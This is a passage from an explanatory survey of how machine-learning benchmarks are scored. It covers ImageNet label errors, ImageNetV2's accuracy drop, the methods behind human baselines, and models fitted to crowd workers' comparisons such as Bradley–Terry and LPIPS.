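All these photographs have a measured frequency of 0.8, but the true average is 0.88 for the originals and 0.71 for the Flickr pictures. Many of the Flickr pictures were confusing ones that scored above their true frequency by chance. A researcher who matches the two sets on measured frequency ends up with a harder test, and cannot detect this from the same ten answers. Engstrom's team also solved a simplified version of the problem exactly. In it, the matched set is a mixture of the intended photographs and the raw pool. The raw pool's share is *k*/(*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of workers per picture and *k* is larger when the true frequencies are closer together. If *k* is 4, that share is 29 per cent with ten workers and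 9 per cent with forty.

They then asked 40 new workers about each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the originals and 80.7 per cent for ImageNetV2, so the new photographs were harder to recognise. Reweighting ImageNetV2 by these better estimates cut the average drop in accuracy by about half, from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model of the remaining error in the estimates cut it to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5, but this further reduction depends on the model's assumptions.

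The new workers earned about twice as much as Recht's and needed a good approval record, which could have affected the comparison. But the bias also appears in Recht's own data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per photograph instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts. They also mention a cause they could not measure, which is that two different crowds had approved the original photographs and only one had approved the new ones.

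Later researchers have attributed much of the drop to photographs with several valid labels. Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, had 14 people relabel ImageNetV2 and found at least two valid labels for 48 per cent of the photographs. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, compared this with about 16 per cent for the original set. When they tested 315 classifiers and accepted any valid label, the drop shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and was under one point for 78 of them.

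The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two sets' labels came from different procedures. The people relabelling ImageNetV2 chose from 20 suggestions per photograph, and five of the more experienced ones then reviewed the difficult cases. Crowd workers labelled the original set from at most eight suggestions at a time. If the first procedure finds more labels, classifiers have more ways to be right on ImageNetV2, and that alone would shrink the drop. An earlier study that sampled 1,000 photographs from each set found several valid labels in 30.0 per cent of the originals and 34.4 per cent of the new ones, a far smaller difference. Errors in the selection frequencies are the better-supported explanation.

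### How many labels are wrong

The labels with at most eight suggestions come from Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, who let workers compare labels side by side. Nobody can keep a thousand categories in mind, so the researchers used six classifiers to propose labels, 7.4 per photograph on average. If all the classifiers agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without further checks. They split the remaining 24,889 photographs into 37,988 tasks. Five workers judged each task, answering yes, no or maybe for every proposed label. They were to answer yes or no only if 95 per cent sure.

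Beyer's team combined the workers' answers with Dawid and Skene's method, which did better than a majority vote on a small set of photographs that experts had also labelled. For animals, they counted the original label as a sixth worker's answer. The new key has 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs and none for the other 3,163. Its main gap is that no worker rechecked half of the photographs. If the classifiers had learned to repeat a mistake in the original labels, it stayed in the new key.

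Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a classifier to find suspicious labels in ten popular test sets. In ImageNet, they flagged 5,440 photographs on which the classifier's confident answer differed from the key. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each photograph and said whether it showed the original label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted an error unless at least three workers chose the original label alone. By this rule, 2,916 labels were wrong:

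- 1,428 where most workers preferred the classifier's suggestion
- 597 where most said that both labels applied
- 293 where most said that neither did
- 598 with no majority for any answer

That is 5.8 per cent of the validation set. The ten test sets averaged at least 3.3 per cent, though CIFAR-10 had only 0.54 per cent. But the workers saw only flagged photographs. Experts then reviewed 1,934 photographs, some flagged and some not, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five. They found problems with 16 per cent of the unflagged photographs, which puts the total for ImageNet at about 20 per cent. In more than half of these unflagged cases, the problem was that a second label also applied. Excluding such cases, the experts' rates imply that about 9 per cent of ImageNet's labels are wrong. The experts also chose "neither" more often than the workers did, perhaps because they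 knew of a better label that was not among the options.

Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 photographs in 2026. They trained seven people, gave them related categories to work on together, and asked them to draw a box around each object that stood out at first glance. They had initially asked for every visible object, but the labels then depended on how hard each person looked. The annotators could see model suggestions and consult a website of expert-verified wildlife photographs. They traced one photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake turned out to be a sidewinder.

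They found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong. Some 1,900 photographs showed none of the thousand categories, and about 4,150 showed a different category from the one in the label. A third of all the photographs had several valid labels.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that for 86 per cent of photographs, this key and Beyer's agree on whether the original label is right. The new key has also needed corrections. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) rechecked 2,597 photographs that Volkov's annotators had marked as uncertain or outside every category, and found that 962 did belong to a category.

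| Who checked | What they looked at | Original labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's makers | 1,500 test photographs | 0.3% |
| Crowd workers, for Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 flagged photographs | 5.8% of the validation set, including 1.2% where both labels applied |
| Experts, for Northcutt and colleagues | 1,934 photographs, flagged and unflagged | about 20%, or 9% without second labels |
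| Crowd workers, for Beyer and colleagues | 24,889 photographs on which classifiers disagreed with the key | 15.7%, by Guo's count |
| Trained annotators, for Volkov and colleagues | all 50,000 photographs | about 12% |

The figures differ partly because the studies define "wrong" differently. On a reasonable reading, about one label in ten names something that is not in the picture.

### What a wrong key does to a score

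Suppose that a test has two categories and that its key is wrong on a share *e* of the items. A system gives the true answer with probability *a*, and its mistakes are independent of the key's. It matches the key if both are right or if both are wrong, since with two categories there is only one wrong answer to give. Its measured accuracy is therefore:

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If the system is right 98 per cent of the time and the key is wrong on 5 per cent of the items, the system's measured score is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.931 + 0.001, or 93.2 per cent. With a thousand categories, the system and the key seldom give the same wrong answer, so the score is closer to 93.1 per cent.

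A system that has learned the key's own errors, as one trained on similar labels might, agrees with the key on every item.

| System | Gives the true answer | Scores against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 100% | 95% |
| Makes 2% errors, independent of the key's | 98% | 93.2% |
| Has learned the key's errors | 95% | 100% |

The least accurate system ranks first. The key's error rate alone is not enough to correct the scores. Solving the formula for *a* gives (score − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*), which correctly turns 93.2 per cent into 98. But it turns the third system's 100 per cent into 105.6, because that system's errors are not independent of the key's.

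Classifiers have learned some of ImageNet's labelling quirks. Most photographs that show a desktop computer also show a monitor and a keyboard. Beyer and his co-authors calculated that a system choosing at random among the valid labels would match the original key on 29.9 per cent of the photographs labelled "desktop computer". Two of the best classifiers matched it on 71.1 per cent. Nothing in such a picture makes "desktop computer" a better answer than "monitor", so the classifiers must have learned which label ImageNet tends to use.

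Northcutt's team looked for the same effect in rankings by comparing 34 classifiers on only the photographs for which workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. On the whole validation set, correcting the labels barely changed the ranking. The reversal may also be partly due to how the researchers found the corrections. ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, had predicted each corrected label, so networks that resemble ResNet-50 had an advantage.

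A test based on the complete relabelling avoids that problem. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, gains only 0.05 percentage points in accuracy when Volkov's labels replace the originals, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, gains 5.1. EVA-02 is still well ahead overall, at 91.4 per cent against 77.6. But on the 2,763 photographs that show a single category and have a wrong original label, EVA-02 is right 35.6 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 46.1 per cent. This pattern would be expected if EVA-02 had learned some of ImageNet's labelling errors in training. However, in the later stages of the relabelling, the annotators saw suggestions from models of the same type as GPT-5.4, which may have biased the new labels in its favour.

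### Hard or mislabelled?

When scores on a test approach the maximum, researchers often build a harder one out of the items that current models get wrong. But a correct answer is also marked wrong when the label is wrong, so the harder test may include mislabeled pictures as well as difficult ones. Guo's November 2026 study measured how often this happens.

Guo tested 66 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet's labels, on the validation set. All 66 failed on the same 1,892 photographs, or 3.8 per cent of the set. Volkov's relabelling has a definite verdict for 1,833 of these. Of those 1,833, 61 per cent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 per cent in the whole set. A further 26 per cent had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11 per cent had a correct label and showed a single object, which is what the maker of a hard test wants.

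Wrong labels are concentrated among the photographs that every classifier failed on, because these include about 21 per cent of all wrongly labelled photographs but fewer than 2 per cent of correctly labelled ones. Requiring another classifier to fail removes a larger share of the correctly labelled photographs than of the wrongly labelled ones. If only ResNet-50 has to fail, a quarter of the photographs remain, and 28 per cent of them have wrong labels.

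The result holds without relying on Volkov's annotators, since by Beyer's key 69 per cent of the 1,892 have wrong labels, an even higher share. It also holds for ImageNetV2, where an independent relabelling found wrong labels on 67 per cent of the 726 photographs that all 66 classifiers missed.

The share of wrong labels varies more among published tests. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that another classifier could not identify however the researchers cropped them. About half of them come from ImageNet, and for 32 per cent of those, every answer that the test accepts is wrong. ImageNet-A also began with pictures that a classifier got wrong, but one annotator, working without seeing any model's answers, found that about 10 per cent of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. ImageNet-A uses only 200 of ImageNet's categories, and people picked out clear pictures of single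 objects after the classifier had failed. The annotator could not decide on 60 of the 200 pictures checked, so the true share could be quite different.

Correcting the answer key does not necessarily raise scores by much. On the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard, Guo's best model rose from 62.5 to 70.5 per cent when he added the newly found labels to the accepted answers. When he accepted only the newly found labels and left out photographs that show no ImageNet category, it rose from 64.3 to 65.3 per cent. The model gained credit for right answers that the old key had rejected, but lost credit for wrong answers that it had accepted.

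Some photographs are hard for classifiers even when their labels are correct. Guo started with the 5,735 photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers misclassified and kept the 444 for which both relabellings found only the original category. A separate group of 36 models got 44 per cent of the 444 right, compared with 22 per cent of the full 5,735.

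## Measuring how well people do on the machine's task

To measure how well people do on a machine's task, researchers have to give people the test and mark their answers, because even a perfect answer key doesn't show how people would score. For years, researchers quoted one person's error rate of 5.1 per cent as "human level" on ImageNet.

### The annotator behind the 5.1 per cent

Russakovsky and colleagues wanted to compare GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 ImageNet competition, with human performance. They built a web page that showed a test photograph next to the 1,000 category names, with similar categories close together and 13 example pictures for each. A person chose five categories, and the answer counted as correct if any of them matched the photograph's label. The competition scored classifiers by the same rule, known as top-5 accuracy.

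The crowd workers who approved ImageNet's labels only had to say whether a picture showed one named thing. Untrained people found it extremely hard to choose from the whole list of categories, and most often failed because they did not know the right one was on it. The researchers therefore relied on two "expert annotators", who had practised and knew ImageNet's categories but were not experts on dogs or birds. Labelling a photograph took about a minute on average, but identifying a breed of dog or a species of monkey could take several.

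| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice photographs | 500 | 100 |
| Test photographs | 1,500 | 258 |
| Annotator's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same photographs | 6.8% | 5.8% |

The first annotator beat GoogLeNet, and the second lost to it by a wider margin. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category, a mistake that becomes rarer with practice. Russakovsky et al. concluded that people need a lot of training to compete on this task. But the two annotators may have differed in more than practice, so their scores don't show how much of the gap further training would have closed.

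The first annotator's lead over GoogLeNet is statistically significant (p = 0.022), so luck in the choice of photographs is unlikely to explain it. The test doesn't show how well other people would do. The choice of photographs alone would make the first annotator's 5.1 per cent error rate uncertain by about one percentage point either way, but the second annotator's error rate was seven points higher.

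### Five trained labellers

Claims of superhuman accuracy on ImageNet began to appear in early 2015. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues examined such claims by testing five members of their research team, because few outsiders would have put in the time. Three of the five had already spent three months checking 182,597 labels that 72 classifiers had proposed for about 40,000 photographs. After a six-month break, all five trained on 3,000 other photographs, with extra practice on groups they found difficult, such as terriers, monkeys and stingrays. They also wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar categories apart.

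The test mixed 1,000 photographs from ImageNet with 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer test set built to resemble it. Each person could consult the guide and 100 example pictures per category, and typically needed 36 hours to finish. They gave one answer per photograph, and the researchers scored the answers by multi-label accuracy, which accepts any valid label. Allowing five guesses would have made some distinctions trivial, because anyone who recognised a turtle could have named all five of ImageNet's turtle categories.

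| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% |

Three of the five trained people beat the best model on ImageNet, and all five beat it on ImageNetV2. Each person's score changed by less than one point between the two sets, while the models lost 5 to 8 points. Crowd workers had found the ImageNetV2 photographs somewhat harder to recognise, but the difficulty made little difference to the trained people, so it cannot fully explain why the models did worse.

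The people made most of their mistakes on animals. All five got the same ten photographs wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. On objects, each of them was more accurate than the best model on both sets. They were also more accurate on photographs they labelled quickly, which suggests that they knew when a picture was difficult and spent longer on it, in one case 40 minutes.

The main doubt about this study is who took the test. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise researchers not to use members of their own team as participants. Three of Shankar's five participants had seen the test photographs before, and all five later helped judge which answers were valid. They took precautions against bias, including the six-month break and mixing the classifiers' answers with their own before judging them. D and E, the two who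 hadn't seen the photographs before, also beat the best model, so familiarity can't explain the whole result. Shankar and colleagues expect that longer training would raise human accuracy further.

Newer models then overtook Person E, the best of the five labelers. For *When does dough become a bagel?*, a panel of five researchers reviewed every apparent mistake that two models made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. One of the models, ViT-3B, had 676 apparent mistakes, and the panel threw out 298 of them because the model's answer was right or arguable, or because the original label was wrong. The researchers then used the corrected labels to rescore Person E and both models on Shankar's 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

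| | All categories | Objects | Animals and other organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person E | 97.4% | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| Greedy Soup | 98.6% | 98.8% | 98.4% |

Both models beat the best person overall, ViT-3B by four photographs and Greedy Soup by twelve. The person still led Greedy Soup on objects, by about one photograph. The review may have slightly favoured the models, because the panel looked again only at photographs that a model had got wrong and so could miss unfair marks against the person. The models' mistakes could also be stranger. The panel judged about 40 per cent of ViT-3B's remaining errors to be obviously wrong to anyone who understood the categories, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

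### The same questions under four viewing conditions

Outsiders can examine how researchers measured people on ImageNet, but not on most tests in which models answer questions about images. Kang and colleagues found that 52 of 101 such tests had no human baseline, and another 28 reported a human score without saying how many people had taken part. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Of the 47 published human scores, 40 were above 70 per cent, and researchers often used them to argue that a test was worth having. Kang and colleagues stress that the original studies may have been careful, but that nobody can now tell how people took the tests.

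To find out how much the missing details matter, the researchers took 96 questions from each of ten tests and reduced each question to two options, the right answer and one wrong one. They recruited 100 people through Prolific and 20 in person, and each answered 240 questions. Another 33 people each answered 192 of the questions with all the original options, which brought the total to 35,136 trials. Online participants first adjusted a box on the screen to the size of a credit card, so that the researchers could control how large each picture appeared. A pattern of visual noise replaced each picture when its display time ended.

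Every participant answered some questions under each of four conditions. The results are for the online participants who chose between two options, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Condition | Time to view the picture | When the question first appeared | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | after the picture | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | before the picture | 68.7% |
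| Free viewing | no fixed limit | after the picture | 75.8% |
| Guided search | no fixed limit | before the picture | 81.0% |

Guided search was the easiest condition on all ten tests. Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points when people could look for as long as they liked, but only 1.8 when they got just a glimpse, presumably because they had no time to search. Even without a time limit, people typically looked for only two or three seconds. Having that extra time and knowing the question in advance together raised scores by 14 points on average, and by 24 on RealWorldQA, one of the ten tests.

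The models' scores ranged from 57 to 93.5 per cent. Of the 13 that beat people after a glimpse, seven lost to people in guided search. The best model, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, beat people in all four conditions.

Three of the ten tests came with a single published human score, and Kang and colleagues could reproduce only one of them.

| Test | Published human score | Guided search | Glimpse |
|---|---|---|---|
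| Winoground | 89.5% | 87.5% | 66.5% |
| MMVP | 95.7% | 82.5% | 65.1% |
| V* | 98.95% | 60.6% | 48.0% |

They caution that the comparison is approximate, since the published scores cover all of each test's questions in their original format. For MMVP, the difference in format makes the gap more puzzling, because its published score counts a pair of questions as correct only if both answers are right. If a person's two answers were independent, 82.5 per cent accuracy on single questions would mean getting only 68 per cent of pairs right.

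V* asks about small details in large images, and the new participants saw pictures at most 6.7 inches wide, with no way to zoom in. They scored 48 per cent after a glimpse, which is what guessing would produce, probably because they could not see the relevant detail. Kang and her co-authors don't treat either gap as a fault in the earlier work, because its human scores were only meant to show that people could solve the tasks.

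The researchers also compared which questions people and models missed. Some models process the picture before they receive the question. For most of these, the errors overlapped most with those of people who had only a glimpse of the picture, but low accuracy alone would predict almost as much overlap. The strongest models process the picture and question together, and their errors overlapped more with those of people who could take their time. The overlap was modest in every case. Corrected for chance, the highest overlap between a model and people was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others in guided search.

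Researchers can't replace human testing by asking models to imitate people. Kang's team told 12 models to predict what a person would answer in each condition, such as after an 80-millisecond glimpse. The models' accuracy varied by at most three points between conditions, compared with 14 for real people.

Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard condition because it is closest to how models take these tests and produces the most agreement between people. For tests that depend on fine detail, they advise researchers to let people zoom in or to state that the screen limited their score.

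### The choices that fix a human score

These studies give a rough idea of how much each choice can move the result.

| Choice | Comparison | Difference in human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | ImageNet annotators with 500 and 100 practice photographs | 6.9 points |
| Viewing time | No fixed limit and 80 milliseconds, with the question after the picture | 8.8 points |
| Question order | Question before and after the picture, with no fixed limit | 5.2 points |
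| Image size | Pictures 6.7 and 2.5 inches wide | 2.7 points |
| Answer format | Two options and the original two to five | 16 to 21 points |

Answer format has the largest effect, but most of it comes from guessing. If a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest from *m* options, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. In guided search, people scored 73.6 per cent with two options on the 192 questions that Kang's team used in both formats, which makes *k* 47 per cent. With the original options, about four per question, they scored 57.8 per cent, which makes *k* 44 per cent. The score fell by 16 points although people knew nearly as many of the answers. Comparing a human score from a two-option test with a machine's score from a four-option test would therefore overstate how well people do relative to the machine.

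Incentives are missing from the table because none of these studies varied them. Kang's team paid its online participants $14 an hour, whereas a flat fee per task, common on Mechanical Turk, rewards speed. Shankar's labellers were working on their own research paper and could spend 40 minutes on one photograph. The CIFAR-10 workers earned three quarters of a cent per image, and hardly anyone would spend 40 minutes on an image for that. Motivated researchers and hurried workers can therefore score very differently even if they are equally able.

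Cowley and colleagues advise testing a study on a few people first, to check that they understand the task and that the pay is fair. They also recommend putting the trials in a different order for each person, so that practice and fatigue don't always affect the same items. Because screens and browsers differ, they suggest asking participants about their equipment.

### The average, best and pooled person

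After the test, researchers still have to turn several people's results into one "human score". Shankar's five labellers show how much this can matter.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Median person | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Best person | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% |

On ImageNet, the model does better than the average person, slightly worse than the median person and clearly worse than the best. On ImageNetV2, it does worse than all three.

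The best person's score is partly luck, because the researcher picks the winner after seeing the results. The same problem affects the best of 72 models. One remedy is to choose the best person on one set of items and report that person's score on another. Person E had the highest score on ImageNet and got 96.5 per cent on ImageNetV2, 0.2 points below the highest score there, so luck played little part in this case.

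Pooling people's answers can produce an even higher score. Russakovsky's two annotators had 204 photographs in common. Both were right on 174, only the first on 19, only the second on 6, and neither on 5. Counting a photograph as correct if either person got it right gives an "optimistic" human error of 2.4 per cent, half of GoogLeNet's 4.9. But to reach that error rate together, the pair would have needed to know who was right on the 25 photographs where only one of them was. The same rule also raises machines' scores. At least one of Shankar's five people was right on 99.5 per cent of the 2,000 photographs, and at least one of the 72 models on 98.7 per cent.

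A majority vote is a fairer kind of pooling, because a real group could submit its answer. Kang and colleagues do not report its accuracy, but their other figures allow an estimate for guided search. Gemini-3.8-Flash missed about 62 of the 960 questions. The majority got 28 of those right and missed the other 34. It also missed between 32 and 71 questions that the model got right, for a total of 66 to 105 misses. Its accuracy was therefore about 89 to 93 per cent, compared with 81 for the average person. This estimate is slightly high because the researchers counted ties as correct. Gemini-3.8-Flash would still beat the majority, but the other five models that beat the average person, with scores of 83 to 88 per cent, probably would not.

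The choice of human score should depend on the claim. The average suits a claim about a typical participant, and a majority vote suits a claim about a machine that would replace a panel. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to justify any human figure that is neither the mean nor the measure they use for the model. It also asks them to report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited.

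### Performance and competence

People may score low on a test because they lack the knowledge or because the test keeps them from showing it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) separates these cases with a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a person or machine knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who once says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the verb, while someone who has never learned Mandarin lacks the knowledge to follow a Mandarin sentence. Babies' clumsy hands drop toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but babies apparently do know something about gravity, because they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface.

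About 28 of the first ImageNet annotator's errors were confusions between similar animals, such as breeds of dog, and these reflect missing knowledge. About 18 others happened because the annotator did not realise that the right category was on the list, though it was usually obvious that the category applied once someone pointed it out. Without those 18, the well-known error rate of 5.1 per cent would have been about 3.9 per cent.

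Firestone is mainly concerned with machines, which can also fail for superficial reasons. For example, some classifiers confidently label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed set of labels and cannot answer "none of these". When people had to choose from the same labels, they agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict. Firestone recommends giving people the machine's limits, as in that experiment, or giving the machine human limits, such as blurred vision. Where neither is possible, researchers can give each a version of the task that suits it. The same reasoning now appears in work on language models, including *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024).

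*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) shows how a difference between people and machines can disappear when the test conditions match. Earlier researchers had cropped and blurred photographs in small steps until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who were right fell by 0.71. Machines' accuracy on the same fragments fell by only 0.14, and the researchers concluded that human vision uses features that machines lack. But they had selected the fragments by testing people. Funke's team selected fragments in a similar way by testing a network, and the network's confidence in the right answer fell by 0.99. People and the network both fail suddenly, but on different fragments. The 0.71 and 0.99 are not strictly equivalent, since the first is a share of people and the second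 is a single network's confidence.

Funke and colleagues offer five checks for such comparisons:

- **Isolate the cause.** People and machines differ in many ways at once, so a researcher who attributes a result to one difference has to rule out the others.
- **Align the conditions.** Where they cannot be the same, the researcher should state the differences and allow for them.
- **Separate necessary from sufficient.** A method that solves a task may not be the only one, or the one that people use.
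- **Test whether the finding generalises.** A result from one set of images may not hold for another.
- **Resist human bias.** It is easy to assume that a machine with a human-like score works in a human-like way.

They illustrate the last point with a test in which people and a network had to tell whether a drawing contained a closed outline. People were right 88 per cent of the time and the network 99.95 per cent. But when the researchers changed the colour of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, whereas people did just as well with white lines as with black. A second network, which processed only small patches of the image, was still right close to 90 per cent of the time, because a short line in the open drawings often had a loose end.

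Even a careful check of the test conditions can lead to the wrong conclusion. Firestone thought that judging whether two shapes are the same was one example of a deep difference between people and networks. People find the task trivial, networks had stayed near chance, and he could find no unfair condition to explain the gap. Funke's team showed that a larger network, already trained on ImageNet, learned to do the task well from 28,000 examples. The earlier networks had been too small or poorly prepared, which comparing test conditions would not have revealed.

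### People as they actually perform

An organisation deciding whether to use a machine may not care what people could do under ideal conditions, because the alternative to the machine is people as they actually work, with lapses and gaps in their knowledge. Firestone treats usefulness as a separate question, since he is asking whether machines see as people do. Cowley and colleagues make a similar distinction about fatigue. A researcher comparing abilities should keep the test short enough to avoid fatigue, but if the job itself is tiring, the test should include it.

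Critics of machines can also overestimate how well people do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability, and argues that researchers have rarely been as sceptical about the human side of the comparison as about the machine side. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, gives a medical example in which raters judged answers to 195 questions from a Reddit forum. They rated 78 per cent of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, but only 22 per cent of the answers physicians had posted there. The physicians' posts are the right baseline for a chatbot that would answer on the same forum, but a poor one for a chatbot that would replace a consultation.

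Testing people under their usual working conditions can raise or lower the human score. Workers can usually zoom in on a picture, look up an unfamiliar snake or ask a colleague, none of which Kang's participants could do, but few workers have a 400-page guide or half an hour for one photograph. A wildlife survey whose volunteers sort thousands of pictures in an evening should compare a classifier with those volunteers at their usual pace. Person E's 97.4 per cent would be the wrong standard for the survey, because it has nobody like Person E to sort its pictures.

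## Scoring ranking systems by workers' comparisons and grades

Besides labelling photographs, workers supply preferences for machines to predict. They may compare items, for example by choosing which of two damaged copies of an image looks closer to the original. They may also grade items one at a time, such as by rating how well each page that a search engine returns suits the searcher.

### From comparisons to scores

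Tamuz and colleagues point out that comparing items tires workers less than rating them on a scale, and that it avoids having to reconcile different workers' use of the scale. The drawback is the number of possible questions. One of their collections, with 433 pictures of floor tiles, allows about 40 million questions of the form "is tile A more like tile B or tile C?" For collections of a few hundred pictures, the researchers typically asked about 35 questions per picture. They chose ten of these at random and the rest to be as informative as possible, given the earlier answers.

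A statistical model can fill in the comparisons that nobody made. The best known is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item *i* a strength *s*ᵢ, and the probability that a worker prefers item *i* to item *j* is:

P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

Suppose that workers compare the results of three programs that sharpen blurry photographs, with 30 votes on each pair.

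| Pair | Votes | Ratio of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 to 10 | A is twice as strong as B |
| B and C | 20 to 10 | B is twice as strong as C |
| A and C | 24 to 6 | A is four times as strong as C |

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit all three results. The first two rows are enough to predict the third, since strengths of 4 and 1 give A a 4/5 chance of beating C, or 24 votes in 30. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. Real votes rarely fit exactly, so software finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. With those strengths, each program's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which is 44 for A.

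A model that gives each item a single strength cannot represent a cycle. If workers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 20 votes to 10, every item has 30 wins. The model then gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair, though no pair was evenly split. Such a cycle can occur when workers judge one pair by sharpness and another by colour.

Tamuz's team used a model of the same form for similarity. It places every picture at a point in space. A picture's strength in a comparison is one divided by the sum of a small constant and its squared distance from the reference picture. If that sum is 1 for one picture and 3 for another, workers should choose the closer picture three times in four. Because all comparisons use the same points, an answer about one reference picture also helps to predict answers about others.

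### Half a million judgements of damaged images

Programs that compress or sharpen photographs need a measure of how close their output looks to the original. Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly because blurring an image changes most of its pixels only slightly but makes it look very different. Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected human judgements to test better measures in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018).

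The BAPPS dataset contains 484,000 judgements by Mechanical Turk workers about which of two damaged image patches looks closer to the original. Workers saw a patch of a photograph, 64 pixels square, beside two damaged versions and had to pick one, a task called a two-alternative forced choice. The damage included noise, blur, small shifts and heavy compression. Each judgement took about three seconds. Two workers judged each example in the training set, and five judged each example in the test sets. The researchers do not say how many different people took part. About 90 per cent of workers passed at least 14 of 15 checks with an obvious answer.

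In the first test, workers could choose what to count as similar, so the team ran a second test that had correct answers. Workers saw two patches for one second each and said whether they were the same. Measures that predicted workers' judgements well in the first test also predicted which pairs they would confuse in the second, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of scores.

The researchers scored each measure by the share of workers who made the same choice. If four of the five workers picked the left-hand patch, a measure that picked it scored 0.8.

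| | Artificial damage | Output of real programs | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-by-pixel difference | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM, a standard formula for image quality | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| AlexNet, an image classifier, used as it was | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| LPIPS, best version overall | 80.2% | 65.2% | 70.2% |
| Human score | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

LPIPS, trained on the workers' choices, compares the activity that two image patches produce inside a neural network. It judged similarity almost as well as people did when the damage was artificial. On the output of real programs, such as those that colour black-and-white photographs, it was barely better than a classifier that had not been trained on similarity judgements.

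### How a measure can beat people without seeing better

A measure can exceed the human score in this table without detecting anything that people miss. Suppose that 80 per cent of workers prefer patch A. A measure that always chooses A agrees with a random worker 80 per cent of the time. Two random workers agree if both choose A or both choose B, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The measure scores 12 percentage points higher than a person because it always gives the majority answer, while one worker in five does not.

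| Workers who prefer A | Score for always choosing A | Score of one worker against another |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Such splits are common. When Tamuz's team asked about random pictures of neckties, two workers agreed 68 per cent of the time, as they would if every question split workers 80–20. For letters of the alphabet, they agreed 58 per cent of the time, equivalent to a 70–30 split on every question.

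Zhang and colleagues give both formulas, and with five votes per example, we can estimate the highest score a measure could get. When votes split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, always choosing the majority scores 100, 80 or 60 per cent, while the human score is 100, 68 or 52 per cent. An average human score of 73.9 per cent could come from a mix of 5–0 and 3–2 splits, in which case choosing the majority would score 78 per cent, or from a mix of 5–0 and 4–1 splits, in which case it would score 84. The highest possible score is therefore between 78 and 84 per cent. In practice it is lower, because a measure cannot predict when most of the five workers happened to disagree with most people.

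*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) still treats 83 per cent, the human score for artificial damage, as the ceiling for this test. By the same arithmetic, the votes allow a maximum score of between 85.5 and 89.1 per cent, so a measure that scored 83 could still improve, and one that scored 85 would not have exceeded human vision.

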